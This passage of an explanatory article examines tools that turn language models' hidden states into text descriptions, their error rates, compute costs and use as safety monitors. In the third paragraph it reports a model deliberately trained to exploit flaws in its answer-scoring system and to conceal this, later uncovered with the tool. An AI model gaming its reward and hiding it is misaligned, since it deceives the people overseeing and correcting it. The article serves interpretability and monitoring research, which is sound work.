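The fraction of variance explained (FVE) reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the Claude models, and the unexplained 20% to 40% could matter here. Whether a hidden state favours Caerleon or Blaenavon may account for very little of its variance, so a description could omit this without lowering its FVE much.

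The descriptions were right more often about a text's general topic than about names or quotations. In one test, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. A claim that recurred at several tokens was more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

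They can be valuable when used that way. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. An AI agent with the tool could find this underlying cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. A recurring theme in the tool's descriptions was a link between odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and known flaws in scoring systems.

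Unlike detecting scattered guessing, detecting a mistake that the model's internal states disagree with can depend on getting a single name right. Denamganaï tested this kind of distinction on one publicly released autoencoder. When the alternatives were descriptions of hidden states from other conversations, the reconstructor matched the right description to the hidden state in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim, it scored the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

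Denamganaï traces the weakness to the training objective, which rewards the verbaliser for a text from which the reconstructor can rebuild one hidden state, but doesn't penalise it when a rival text would have worked as well. Adding matched false descriptions to the training might help. Having another model paraphrase the text did little damage to the reconstruction, so the verbaliser and reconstructor had not simply developed a private code. The experiment was limited because it used the reconstructor in place of a human reader, assumed that the verbaliser's original description was true, and covered only claims that could be checked against the conversation. Contradicted errors involve claims about what a model represents but doesn't write, which are harder to check.

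A description can also contain information that the hidden state does not. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) presents evidence consistent with verbalisers using information in their own weights instead of the hidden states. For the Welsh town, a verbaliser copied from Mistral-7B-Instruct might write "Caerleon" because it makes the same mistake, while a larger one might write "Blaenavon" because it has learned the correct answer, suggesting a contradiction that doesn't exist.

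Compute also limits the method, because the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every hidden state. Applying it to every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Probes need much less compute, so they can be run far more widely.

Even so, developers increasingly want such tools. Models can now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch faults by reading what they write. In Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team gives this as one reason it has turned towards monitoring hidden states directly. The company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate those states into text, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that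 the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

Contradicted errors could help measure that reliability, because the true answer is known. Researchers could collect questions like the one about the Welsh town, generate descriptions at the token just before the answer, and count how often the right name appears. They would then repeat the count with the same verbaliser and hidden states from unrelated questions about Wales. If "Blaenavon" appeared just as often, the name would be coming from the verbaliser or the general topic, and the description would not be evidence that the model had represented the right answer.
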